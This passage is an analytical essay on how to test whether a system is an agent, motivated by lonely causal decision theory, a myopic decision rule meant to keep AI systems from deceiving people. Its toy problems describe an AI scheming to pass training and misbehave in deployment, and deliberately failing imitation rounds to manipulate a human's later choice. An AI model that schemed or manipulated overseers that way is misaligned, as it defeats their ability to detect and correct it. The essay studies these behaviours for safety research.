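# Behavioral and mechanistic tests for whether a system is an agent

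## Why a myopic decision rule needs to know which things are agents

An agent, in the sense roughly shared by philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, is something that acts as it does because of the results it expects. People are the standard example, and a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is another. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, even if it stops the water as well as a plumber could. Thermostats, chess programs, insects and the neural networks behind current AI systems fall somewhere in between. Researchers have proposed several tests for classifying them, but the tests do not always give the same result.

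One proposed design in AI safety is a decision rule under which a system deliberately ignores how its actions influence other agents. To follow this rule, the system needs to know which things are agents, a question that often matters little in other contexts. Given a causal model of a situation, it must identify the variables that are agents' decisions.

### Causal graphs, interventions and policies

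A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of sliding to the other. Its final position is X. Cheese lies in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left one with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U. Going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left yields it with probability 0.30.

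An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If someone picks up the mouse and puts it down on the right, X is "right" whatever the value of D, so D no longer affects X, and the chance of cheese is 0.9. A softer kind of intervention changes how one variable depends on another without removing the dependence. For example, scattering sand on the ice makes the mouse slip less.

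A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is a direction, or a probability for each direction. If it could smell the cheese first, its policy would have one entry for "cheese on the left" and another for "cheese on the right".

In an ordinary causal model, every variable, including D, has an equation that determines it from its causes and some random noise. Game theorists use the same graph but label D as a decision node, which has no equation until the agent supplies a policy. This label adds information that the arrows don't contain. If we replaced the mouse with a clockwork toy that always rolls right, D would still influence X, and X would still determine whether the toy reaches the cheese, but D would no longer be a decision. Modelers mostly add these labels by hand and, as Kenton and colleagues complain,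 often without much justification.

### Myopia as a guard against deception

In this field, myopia means short-sightedness in planning. The entry *Myopia* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, describes the extreme case as an agent that considers only its immediate reward.

Proponents of myopia want it as a way to prevent one kind of deception, in which an AI system behaves well while its developers train and check it, then pursues something else once they deploy it. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) suggests that such deception can be viewed as giving up reward now for reward later. A system that never makes that trade would seem to have no reason to deceive. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, add a practical argument. They say that nobody has a good definition of deception, and that forbidding deceptive acts one at a time misses any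 the developers failed to imagine. They would rather forbid something broader and easier to state that includes deception, even if the system loses some ability as a result.

The obvious way to make a system myopic, having it place no value on anything after the current episode, is too weak. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. A system that counts only the current episode should press it. But suppose the system knows that it reasons the same way in every episode. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too and left it with the −10, so it expects to be 9 better off by refraining, even though it places no value on the future. Uncertainty about the date can also make it refrain. Suppose the −10 instead falls on every step after the thousandth, and the system is unsure which step it is at. Once it assigns more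 than a 10% chance to being past the thousandth step, the expected penalty exceeds the +1 and it refrains. Training the system only on short-term rewards doesn't help much either, since it may not produce short-sighted reasoning.

Shimi and Hubinger therefore looked for myopia in the decision rule itself. Their rule has little to do with time, since a system that follows it may plan decades ahead as long as no agent is on the path between its action and the result. One commenter on their post found "myopia" a misleading name, and the reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia". Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) still uses the time-based sense, applying "myopic" to a model that cares only about doing well in ways that people can verify shortly after it answers.

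### The rule: lonely causal decision theory

The starting point is causal decision theory (CDT). For each available action, a CDT system imagines an intervention that sets its own decision node to that action, follows the arrows forward, and works out the expected utility. It takes the action with the highest figure. Lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, does the same on a damaged copy of the graph:

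1. Take the causal graph of the situation, with every agent's decision marked.
2. Find each path that leads from the system's present decision to any other decision node, and cut the last link on it, the arrow that enters the other node. The system's own later decisions count as other decision nodes.
3. Each of those nodes now lacks an input. Fill the gap with a fixed prior over the system's own action, that is, a set of probabilities for what it will do which the actual choice cannot alter.
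4. Choose as CDT would on the altered graph.

Let A be the system's action and H a human decision that depends on it. Step 3 replaces the conditional probability P(H | A) with the average P′(H) = Σₐ π(a) P(H | A = a), where π is the prior over the system's actions. In the altered model, the human still reacts to the system, but only to this prior, so trying different actions in step 4 no longer affects H.

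Shimi and Hubinger do not know how the system should compute the prior, and say that the method makes no difference in their own problems. It can matter when the system influences a later variable through a route that contains no agents, and a later decision also influences that variable. In their example of a paperclip factory, the system has a reason to lay the first brick if its prior has its later self continuing the construction, but not if its prior has its later self doing nothing.

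The cuts apply only when the system makes a choice. It can still learn an accurate world model that includes its real influence on people. Hubinger said in the comments that the system should know those causal chains exist but not care about them.

### What the rule does in four problems

Shimi and Hubinger test the rule on small decision problems. In the imitation problem, a human picks one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the system scores 1 if it picks the same action as the human. In the causal diagram, arrows run from both choices to the score. No path leads from the system to the human, so LCDT has no arrow to cut. The expected scores for the two actions are 1/4 and 3/4, so LCDT takes the second, as CDT would.

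Now suppose a human judges the system's answer, scoring it 1 if it is the answer she wants and 0 otherwise. The arrows run from the system's answer to her decision and from her decision to the score. CDT gives the answer she wants. LCDT cuts the arrow into her decision and uses the prior over the system's answers instead. If that prior gives the wanted answer a probability of r, then in the altered model she approves with probability r whatever the system says, so every answer has the same expected score and the system is indifferent between them. The paper acknowledges that such a system could not even ask someone to open a door. If a simple comparison computes the approval instead, with no human on the path, LCDT answers correctly.

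The loss has a benefit in a problem called iterated imitation. The system imitates a human over n rounds and knows what she will do in all but the last. If it has been wrong in every earlier round, she copies its final action; otherwise she chooses at random in the final round. If a match scores 1 in each earlier round and R in the last, honest imitation scores n − 1 + R/2 on average, while deliberate failure followed by a certain match scores R. So for any R above 2(n − 1), a system using CDT fails on purpose for n − 1 rounds in order to control the human's final action. A system using LCDT cuts every arrow from its early actions to her final choice, so it finds no gain in failing and imitates her honestly throughout.

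In the fourth problem, a system cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer sees what it does, or in deployment, where misbehaving brings a larger reward. An ordinary schemer does best by cooperating some of the time, so that it survives into deployment. An LCDT system always misbehaves, because it has cut the link between its action and the overseer's reaction and so gives that reaction no weight. Shimi and Hubinger count this as success because the developers see the bad behavior in training and can correct it. In the comments, Hubinger described the aim as a system that misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training, which is a separate question from whether the system behaves well.

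LCDT is meant to do useful work through imitation, above all of an idealized human who can consult simulated copies of herself. Outside imitation, the rule behaves strangely even when everything is correctly marked as an agent or a non-agent. One commenter imagined an LCDT system that considers burning someone's kite. The owner will next decide whether to move the kite left, move it right or wave her arms in anger, and the system assumes that its own action cannot affect her decision. Its model can therefore contain a burnt kite and an owner who is most probably still flying it. The commenter called this model incoherent. Hubinger accepted that it was odd but replied that a system which only imitates does not need to get such cases right. That reply seems fair for a pure imitator, but not for a system that acts in a world with people in it.

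### Who puts in the marks

All four results depend on diagrams in which someone has already marked the agents. Shimi and Hubinger draw both humans and artificial agents as red rectangles, and state that they assume the problem description includes this annotation. They write that all the guarantees disappear without it. Their example is a model that represents a human as a set of gears, none of which is an agent by itself. LCDT would then have no human decision node to treat differently, and an LCDT agent would deceive the human as readily as a CDT agent would. The arithmetic of a two-round version of iterated imitation with R above 2 supports this, since an LCDT agent deliberately fails the first round if the mark on the human's last choice is removed.

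In a toy problem on paper, it is easy to mark which things are agents. This is harder in a world model that a machine has learned from data, and the post offers only tentative ideas for doing it. Such a model might form the concept of an agent unprompted, as a language model might after reading many texts about people. Another possibility is to train the system to imitate how humans attribute beliefs and desires. Humans see agents in too many places, but according to the post, that is an error on the safe side for this purpose.

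### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the human habit they want to borrow. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

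Dennett holds that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behavior, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to find out. He rejects the rival view that a belief is like a virus, an internal condition that a good enough examination of the brain would confirm or rule out.

Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to raise an obvious objection to his own position. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett still doesn't count it as a believer, because the intentional stance adds no predictive power when everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to match. With a chess computer, the stance narrows dozens of legal moves to a handful, and often no other method of prediction is practical.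 A thermostat just about qualifies, with half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. But its "belief" that the room is cold has very little content, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and switch. The content would grow if the thermostat had eyes, ears and a choice of fuel suppliers, but there is no particular point at which belief would begin.

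This is awkward for LCDT, which has to label every node as an agent or not. The right label may also depend on the observer. Dennett imagines Martians who predict human beings particle by particle and never need to think of them as agents. He insists that they would miss a real pattern: countless different finger movements all amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to the order. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) concludes from the same essay that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, though how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is objective. If so, a capable enough AI is in the Martians' position. It may have the least use for the intentional stance, and so be the most likely to fail to label people as agents.

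### Three kinds of test

A behavioral test applies the intentional stance by checking whether a goal accounts for a system's observed inputs and outputs better than a plain description does. Kenton and colleagues cite a formal version by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which defines an agent as a system whose behavior an objective function helps to compress, and which uses a Bayesian calculation to compare the two explanations. The test is weak because it relies only on a record of what the system did, and the record of a rock in a pipe perfectly fits the goal of stopping water.

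An adaptation test changes what a system's actions lead to and checks whether its policy changes in response. Kenton and colleagues define agents in these terms, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left once it has had time to learn this. A rock, by contrast, stays the same size when the pipe is widened. The test requires someone who can change the surroundings and a system that can learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on its policy, even a very clever mouse will still go right because it has had no chance to learn about the move.

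An internal test looks inside the system, for example at the activations of a neural network, for goals or planning. The clearest case for such tests is in the comments under jbkjr's post. Chris Leong describes a metal ball that seems to pursue something because a magnet is steering it. It looks like an agent from outside, but examining its interior reveals no goals and no capacity to model alternatives. Rohin Shah asks why a system that has looked goal-directed in every situation so far should still look goal-directed in a new one. Shah thinks the intentional stance alone cannot explain this, but facts about how the system works inside might. jbkjr agrees that such facts help with prediction but would still define agency by behavior.

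Adaptation tests and internal tests together make up the mechanistic tests, since both examine how the behavior comes about. "Mechanism" has two senses in this literature. For Kenton and colleagues, a mechanism is a variable in a causal model that states how another variable depends on its causes. In their mouse example, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. When jbkjr writes of a "mechanistic" stance, the word refers to the neurons and circuits inside a network.

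The adaptation test uses mechanisms only in the causal-model sense, and an experimenter can run it without looking inside the system. To test the mouse, she puts it in the grid many times with the cheese mostly on the right, waits until its habits settle, and counts how often it goes right. She then repeats this with the cheese mostly on the left. If the counts differ, the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

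## Choosing what to test: boundaries and variables

Before counting anything, the experimenter in the cheese example has decided that the mouse is the system, that its direction is the output, and that its final position and the cheese are worth recording. She could instead have chosen the mouse together with whoever trained it, or a whole colony, as the system. *Agency from a Causal Perspective* lists bacteria, football teams, governments and the characters that a language model plays as possible agents. Anyone testing a football team first has to decide whether to test the team or its players.

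Every kind of test requires someone to choose boundaries or variables. To run a behavioral test, experimenters have to decide where the system ends, because that determines which events are its inputs and outputs. To run an adaptation test, they have to choose which policy to watch and which consequences to change. Researchers who look inside a network have to decide which internal quantities could count as a goal or a plan. Different choices can lead to different verdicts on whether the same physical system is an agent.

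### Four properties of an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every judgment about whether a system is an agent depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They adapt four properties of an agent from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) and try to show that each depends on a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

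An agent needs individuality, meaning a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing. The boundary can also include the process that created the system. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would not change its behavior, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one.

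Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the choice of boundary affects the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For a program that uses a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The value function, which gives the reward to expect from each situation, changes with this choice, and the optimal policy can change too. The average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start does not change, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times without drawing a boundary.

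An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Other cases are harder to classify. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls off it. The two move through the air in almost the same way, and the difference lies mostly in a split second of muscle movement at the edge, which a record that starts in mid-air would omit. For Abel and colleagues, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the frame, which here is the list of causal variables.

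Normativity means having goals, but any behavior can be interpreted as pursuing some goal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits every behavior, because no action scores better than any other. A tester therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals count, such as a preference for simple ones.

Finally, an agent adapts, meaning that its inputs influence its outputs in light of its goals. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold. This counts as adaptation if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change, because the thermostat always does the same thing at the same temperature. The same question arises for language models with fixed weights. Such a model might read that gravity in a simulated world has weakened and steer its character differently as a result. The model's function from text to text is the same as before, but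 the way it moves the character has changed, so whether its policy has changed depends on which of these "policy" refers to.

### How the list of variables changes the labels

Kenton and colleagues accept that their method, which infers labels from experiments, gives results that depend on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves out a decision, the method labels that decision's children in the graph as decisions, and if the modeler leaves out a utility, it labels that utility's parents as utilities.

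Whether a variable is labeled a decision or a utility can depend on which other variables the modeler includes. For example, a designer draws a blueprint (B), which determines the finished thermometer (T), which determines whether the reading is correct (C), giving the graph B → T → C. If people began to measure temperature on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the method labels B a decision and C a utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the new scale appears to change the thermometer directly, so T becomes a decision aimed at C. If the modeler instead leaves out correctness, the designer appears to adjust the blueprint to get a particular thermometer, so T becomes a utility.

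T can be a decision in one graph and an ordinary variable in another because its mechanism means something different in each. With the blueprint in the graph, T's mechanism describes how blueprints turn into thermometers, which a new scale doesn't change. Without the blueprint, it describes which thermometers get built, and that does depend on the scale. The same thing happens if the experimenter records only the location of the cheese and the mouse's final position. The mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right, but only 25% of the time when she moves the cheese mostly to the left. Its position seems to adapt, so it is labeled a decision, although the ice also affected it.

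Every version of the thermometer contains an agent somewhere. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one plausible list of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. They credit this claim to Kenton and colleagues and don't work out an example. We can build one, though, because Kenton and colleagues guarantee that their method finds a decision only if the model also contains the outcome the decision is meant to affect, or a variable between the decision and that outcome.

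Suppose an AI system's score depends on a human judge's approval, but the judge doesn't care about the score and only wants customers to receive correct answers. One modeler includes the system's answer, the judge's verdict and the score. An experimenter reverses the scoring, so that approval earns 0 and rejection earns 1. Neither this nor any other change to the scoring affects how she judges answers, so the method does not label her verdict a decision. Another modeler adds a variable for whether customers receive a correct answer. Now the experimenter can arrange for rejected answers to be sent to customers and approved ones to be discarded. Once the judge learns of this, she reverses her verdicts, and the method labels them decisions. Both lists of variables look reasonable. A modeler thinking only about what the AI system wants might choose the shorter one, and LCDT would then not cut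 the arrow into the judge's verdict.

The level of detail in the graph also affects which agents are found. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In a detailed graph, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, an actor that follows the critic's ratings and a critic that tries to predict accurately. If the graph contains only the action, the resulting state and the reward, they find a single agent that pursues reward. They accept both graphs as accurate but reject a third that treats only the critic as an agent, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward.

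### Is the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the variables, experiments determine the labels, and a modeler can get them wrong, as the rejected actor-critic graph shows. Speed, too, is defined only relative to something, but it is not a matter of taste. Their claim that a test cannot supply its own frame is more convincing. They leave open which principles should guide the choice, but suggest Dennett's as one candidate, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains.

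LCDT's purpose narrows the choice considerably, because the labels have to cover every other decision through which the system's action could have an effect. Bohr's stick doesn't matter by that standard, since LCDT cuts the arrow into the person's decision whoever the stick belongs to. The thermometer matters a little. If the model omits the blueprint and labels the thermometer a decision, LCDT still stops the system from planning to influence the designer, but it also makes the system plan as if it could not bend the thermometer. The judge matters most, because the shorter list removes the label from the only human decision in the model.

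Barandiaran and colleagues would object to drawing the boundary according to an observer's purpose. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If agents were like that, each would need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this objection. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require an agent to define itself. A bacterium produces and maintains its own membrane, which determines where it ends, and its survival determines what counts as success. On their account, a bacterium that swims toward food is an agent, but a person shaking with a Parkinson's tremor is not acting, and neither is a kitten being warmed by its mother.

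The regress is a serious problem for a theory of how agents come to exist, but less so for someone labeling a graph, who can draw a boundary without first proving that she is an agent. Requiring a system to make its own boundary would also exclude too much for this purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues note that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together and because the whole does something a designer or observer finds useful. An LCDT system needs other AI systems labeled whether or not they maintain themselves. The tremor example is still useful because it shows that the label applies to decisions rather than to people. An LCDT system that hands a full cup to someone with a tremor should be free to predict the spill.

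### Choosing variables, and two difficulties

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that each represent something that matters to the question, either as a means of influence for an agent or as something valuable in itself. In a model of a recommendation system, these might be the content it selects and the user's preferences. The modeler should be able to say how to measure and change every variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover all the possibilities without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, so a model of the mouse should not have separate variables for "on the left" and "on the right". They add that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents, but they give no rule for setting it.

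This advice suits a modeler who picks variables one at a time. A machine that learns its own world model may use variables that no modeler would have picked. A single node might hold the state of a whole room, including its vases, its conveyor belt and the people who work there. If LCDT treats that node as a decision, the system plans as though it could not affect the vases, so it gives no weight to breaking one. If LCDT treats the node as an ordinary variable, the system can plan to manipulate the people. Avoiding both problems requires splitting the node so that the people's decisions have their own nodes.

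Splitting doesn't help when agents move around. Suppose a model represents a game like Minecraft as a grid of locations, with a node for the contents of each cell. Players walk from cell to cell, so no single node represents a player. An adaptation test would probably give useless results, because moving some treasure would make the players take new routes and change the contents of cells all over the map. The test might label almost every cell a decision.

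*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a forum post that presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat, gives a more general version of this difficulty. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes that separates an inside from an outside, so anyone who knows the values of those nodes can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. Some theorists use it to define the boundary of an agent. This definition works for an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But if the agent's path depends on what it perceives, no fixed set of nodes encloses the agent and nothing else. A modeler could add a node that follows the agent, but would first have to solve the original problem of recognizing the agent.

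One possible solution, from the discussion under the post, is to let the variables be functions of the original model rather than nodes in it. An example is the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin happens to be. But variables defined this way may have no clear place in the causal graph, which makes it hard to say what the agent's inputs and outputs are. This is a serious problem for LCDT, because the rule works by cutting arrows in the graph.

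Defining such functions too freely also causes problems. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method for checking whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then change the activations and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be any function, every algorithm fits every network perfectly under mild conditions. In experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. A researcher using an unrestricted map could therefore "find" planning in a network that does not plan. The paper suggests allowing only linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

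### A checklist for fixing the frame

Before running any of the tests, a tester should:

1. Write down what the labels are for. For LCDT, they are for finding every other decision that the system's action could influence.
2. Draw the boundary of each candidate agent, and say whether its designers or its training process fall inside.
3. Name its inputs and outputs, using variables that follow it if it moves.
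4. Include at least one thing that each suspected decision might be for, even if the AI system has no stake in it.
5. Split any variable that mixes people's decisions with objects.
6. Say how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism.
7. Decide in advance which goals count, which changes in behavior count as adaptation, and which maps from activations to variables are allowed.
8. Repeat the test with a finer and a coarser set of variables, and report any label that changes.

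## Testing from observed behavior

Once the tester has drawn the boundary and chosen the variables, they can use a behavioral test to check whether assuming the system has a goal predicts the record of inputs and outputs better than a plain description does.

### The agent-or-device calculation

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It describes a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Most systems can be described both ways, but one description is usually more useful. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple.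 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as an agent that wants to win at Go is much shorter than describing it as a device, which takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The calculation needs a probability for the recorded outputs, y, given the recorded inputs, x, under each kind of description. For devices, the tester lists candidate mappings and gives each one a prior weight w_d, with the weights adding up to 1. Each candidate d assigns some probability to the record, and the device mixture is the weighted average:

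P(y | x, device) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

For agents, the tester lists possible goals and gives each a weight w_u. Predicting actions from a goal requires a model of the environment, which the tester uses to work out the best actions for each goal in each situation. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

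Suppose there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. If the system took the best action T⁺ times and another action T⁻ times, the probability of the record is (1 − ε)^T⁺ · (ε/3)^T⁻. The tester doesn't know the error rate ε, so she averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The integral has a closed form:

π_u(y | x) = (1/3)^T⁻ · T⁺! · T⁻! / (T + 1)!

Here T is the total number of steps. If several actions tie for best, the probability is shared equally among them. Ten best actions out of ten have a probability of 1/11, and nine out of ten have a probability of 1/330. Guessing at random among four actions would give any particular sequence of ten a probability of about one in a million, so even an imperfect pursuit of the goal counts strongly in its favor. The agent mixture then averages over goals:

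P(y | x, agent) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Finally, the tester gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | record) = P(y | x, agent) / [P(y | x, agent) + P(y | x, device)]

### Six paths through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves up, down, left and right among walls and four colored balloons. They chose its paths themselves, so the movements were the test's only evidence. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains simple reactive systems that register only what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and their own last move. There are 24 possible contexts and four possible responses to each, which gives 4²⁴ deterministic devices, on the order of 10¹⁴. Devices can make mistakes too, and the calculation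 averages over their error rates in a similar way.

The results are negative log likelihoods (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gives to the path), so lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column converts the difference into odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
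| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 940, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or about 0.999. The paper's posterior for the wall-follower does not match the likelihoods printed beside it, so the odds above come from the likelihoods.

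Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. The circling path repeats a few reactions, so treating the triangle as a reactive device predicts the path well. Treating it as pursuing a balloon predicts the path worse than random guessing, which scores 34.66 for 25 steps with four possible moves at each step. The slow route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because so few reactive devices would have reached that balloon at all.

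The other paths show how much the verdict depends on the two lists. An agent with a single fixed goal explains the switching path very badly, with a score of 92.14, so on that definition the triangle would be a device. Orseau and colleagues let the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the triangle then counts as an agent. For the random path, guessing scores 138.63, which is better than both mixtures. But the calculation includes only devices and agents, so it gives "device" a probability of 0.92 and "agent" a probability of 0.08.

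The wall-follower result is less convincing than its odds suggest. Orseau and colleagues admit that the wall-follower may seem to want to avoid walls, but argue that a simple turning rule describes it better. However, their list of goals contains only balloons, so the experiment never compares the rule with the goal of avoiding walls. It shows only that the rule predicts the path better than the pursuit of a balloon does, as anyone would have expected. In another respect, the test is biased against devices, because the calculation for agents uses a full map of the grid while a device registers only one cell. A device with a map and a fixed list of turns could also go straight to the magenta balloon.

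### How the priors affect the verdict

A tester could include every possible program instead of choosing the lists by hand. Orseau and colleagues, following Solomonoff, consider giving each device a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its shortest program in bits, so devices with shorter programs start with more weight. The mixture then learns to predict any computable behavior.

However, one of these programs is a planner, which takes a goal and computes the best actions for it. If the planner is c bits long, then writing any goal into it produces a device only about c bits longer than the goal. The device mixture therefore gives every record at least 2^−c times the probability that the agent mixture gives it, so the odds in favor of an agent can't rise above 2^c to 1, however long the record is. That limit may be high, but the list of devices now contains every agent, so a verdict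 of "device" no longer rules out planning toward a goal.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for the time they take to run. A device that contains a planner is then penalized for the time it spends planning, while the agent description is not. This separates the device and agent descriptions again but can overcorrect. If every device can also be described as an agent with a suitable goal, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, but do not derive its size. They also mention priors that depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. With such priors, Dennett's Martians and human beings would reach different verdicts from the same record.

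Preferring simple explanations doesn't settle which goal a system has, either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more than one pairing of a goal and a way of planning for it fits the same policy. A chess player who makes terrible moves may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. They also show that even a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true pairing from others that would be very harmful to act on. Observing the policy in more environments doesn't help, so the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as good planning. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system acts near-optimally. For LCDT, inferring the wrong goal is less harmful than mislabeling whether a system is an agent, because LCDT cuts the arrow into the chess player's decision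 whether she is trying to win or to lose.

### Asking for consistent beliefs and goals

Another approach is to check whether an observer can consistently interpret the system as having beliefs and acting well on them, instead of comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, develop this approach for machines whose internal workings the observer already knows. Their test therefore relies on more than behavior, though later work applies the same idea to outward behavior alone. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world and receives only clues about it.

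An interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden state of the world. Biehl and Virgo impose two conditions. First, when an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. Second, the machine must always output the best action for its current belief and the goal. If both conditions hold, they call the machine together with the decision problem an agent.

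In one example, a machine's internal state is a single number, m, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Under the interpretation, m is the probability the machine assigns to the world being in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose m is 0, so the machine is certain of state 2 and outputs 1. In the decision problem, this action leaves the world equally likely to be in either state, and the next input will be 1 with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If the next input is 1, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for state 1 of (1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25. The machine's formula also changes m from 0 to 0.25. The formula agrees with Bayes' rule for every other internal state and input, and an earlier proof shows that the outputs are optimal.

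Biehl and Virgo require only that the machine reasons consistently, so it could be an agent even if its beliefs about its surroundings were completely wrong. This part of the definition fits people, who are often wrong. The requirement of exact Bayesian updating fits them much less well, because people update their beliefs only approximately.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, apply the idea to behavior alone. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is far more than a single record of its behavior would show. They then look for an imagined environment, with a condition for success, in which this behavior maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

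The beliefs that fit this kind of goal can differ from the actual probabilities. Suppose a system succeeds at its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed at the next step, it would need to take action A in room X or action B in room Y. The system is probably in room X, but there it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain, so it should choose B, as though it were certain of being in room Y. An observer who predicted its action from the most probable room would wrongly expect A.

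Their main result, which is a problem for behavioral tests, is that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though possibly a trivial one. They also show that for any deterministic behavior, there is an imagined environment in which only that behavior is optimal. The proof uses an environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behavior. A clockwork toy that always rolls right can then be interpreted as perfectly rational, with the belief that any other move would make its goal unreachable. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo say their work calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

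The result rules out a test that checks only whether some goal fits. It matters less for a test that compares goals with each other, because the goal "do exactly what this toy does" is no shorter than a description of the toy and should have no advantage over one. McGregor and colleagues accept that explaining a real system this way would not be useful, and say that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. The tester still has to restrict the possible goals, as the list of four balloons did in the gridworld.

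### Measuring a degree of goal-directedness

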